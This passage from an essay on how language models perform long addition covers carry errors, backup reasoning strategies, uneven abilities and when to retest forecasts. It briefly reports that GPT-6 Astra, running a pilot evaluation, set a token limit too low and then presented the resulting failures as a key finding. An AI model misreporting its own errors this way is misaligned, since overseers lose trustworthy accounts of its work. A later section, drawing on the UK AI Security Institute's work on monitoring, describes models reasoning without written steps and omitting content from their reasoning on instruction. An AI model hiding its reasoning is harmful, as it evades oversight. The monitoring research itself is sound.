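Bie and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other large models on long addition, using 100 sums of each length and asking for just the answer. Most of the models were already making errors at 20 digits. The paper doesn't report how much reasoning the models did before answering, so its results don't show how much written working would help.

To see whether one carry error makes another more likely, they selected sums with exactly 15 columns that total 9 or 10, which are typically about 75 digits long. With an independent chance *p* of error on each carry, a model gets exactly *i* right before its first error with probability

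p(1 − p)ⁱ.

With *p* at 2%, it would get all 15 carries right 74% of the time. The models' errors often followed this pattern closely, although several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last column.

We would expect independent errors from a model that repeats one imperfect procedure in every column. A separate set of heuristics for each column could produce the same pattern if the sets were about equally reliable, so an evaluator can use the formula without knowing which the model has.

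The formula stops being useful if the model can run code. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition, and it was much more accurate on long sums. Its remaining errors came from answering without the program or miscopying the result, and neither has much to do with carries.

### Choosing to reason for longer

In the Siegler and Shrager model, a child counts when no recalled answer is strong enough. A language model would have a comparable backup strategy if it wrote out more of its working on problems where its quick answer was unreliable. Dalton's main experiments can't show this, because the prompt told the model whether to write out its working.

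A version of Olmo 3 trained for extended reasoning used disproportionately more tokens as the sums got longer, and the reward copy kept solving more of the longer sums as the token limit rose. But the length of a sum is visible in the prompt, so a model could learn to write more on long sums without any signal of how reliable its quick answer would be.

Dalton also discusses two studies of when reasoning is useful. Venhoff and others argued in 2025 that models often have the mechanisms for reasoning before post-training, and that post-training mainly teaches them when to use those mechanisms. This resembles the strategy choice model, in which experience changes how often a child uses a known method. Boppana and others found in 2026 that much of a model's written reasoning is unnecessary for its final answer, though less so on difficult problems. When the reasoning is unnecessary, the model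 resembles a child who already knows the answer but counts anyway.

The version of Gemini that could run code could answer with or without running a program. Running one was slower but more reliable, and some of the model's errors came from not doing so. Those errors alone don't show whether it skipped the program because it was confident or for some other reason.

A better test would compare sums of the same length. An evaluator could measure how often a model gets 147 + 255 and 147 + 293 right without writing out any steps, then let it decide how much to write. A model that relies on the one-column rule and has a backup strategy should write more for 147 + 255, while a model that decides based on the sum's length should write about the same for both. Testing leading models would require much longer sums, because they rarely get these wrong. Even a working backup strategy would miss some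 errors, since a model, like a child, can be confident in a wrong answer.

### What uneven abilities show

The leading models now prove theorems that were open for decades. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has helped solve long-standing open problems. Yet models do much worse on some ordinary office tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on work its staff do, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

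*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the test, the best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average. They generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

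Models can still do some of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates it. The strongest models also have different weaknesses. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

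We would expect such unevenness from a patchwork of heuristics, but it doesn't establish that a model has one. The child vendors in Kolkata were also very good at one kind of arithmetic and poor at another, but many of them used sound methods at the market. A model could likewise have a reliable procedure for proofs and none for judging whether an experiment worked. It may also have had more practice on tasks that a program can grade.

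It is also becoming harder to predict where models will fail. Mollick (2026) argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' gaps are no longer about simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. An evaluator can easily specify "sums whose tens digits add to nine", but a category like "experiments that need good judgement" doesn't clearly identify which experiments will go wrong.

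### Reasoning without written steps

A model's strategy would be easier to identify if the model always needed to write out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

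凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which models had to solve math problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

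An evaluator can't assume that a model needs written steps to solve a hard problem, or that the steps it writes produced the answer. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

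### When to repeat a forecast

An evaluator should recheck a forecast whenever the model's training, tools or reasoning budget changes. The reasoning budget is the limit on how much reasoning the model can write before answering.

| Change | How it can affect the forecast | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | A different strategy may take over, or the model may stop finishing its answers | Problems on which the old strategy and likely new ones give different answers |
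| A new tool | Errors may depend on whether the model uses the tool | How often the model uses it, and whether it copies the result correctly |
| A different reasoning budget | The model may run out of room, or have enough room for a slower method | Problems of different lengths, counting unfinished answers as failures |

The effect of a token budget is sometimes easy to calculate. If a model uses 25 tokens for each column of a sum, a budget of 2,000 tokens covers 80 columns, so its accuracy should fall sharply on longer sums. Doubling the budget would raise that limit to about 160 columns if the model kept using the same method.

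A small test can reveal a large change of strategy. Suppose a model used to get half of sums like 147 + 255 right, and an updated version gets 38 out of 40 right. If the updated version still used the old strategy, its chance of doing at least that well would be less than one in a billion. An evaluator would need a much larger test, with more than a thousand sums for each version of the model, to reliably detect a small change such as a rise in error rate from 2% to 4%.
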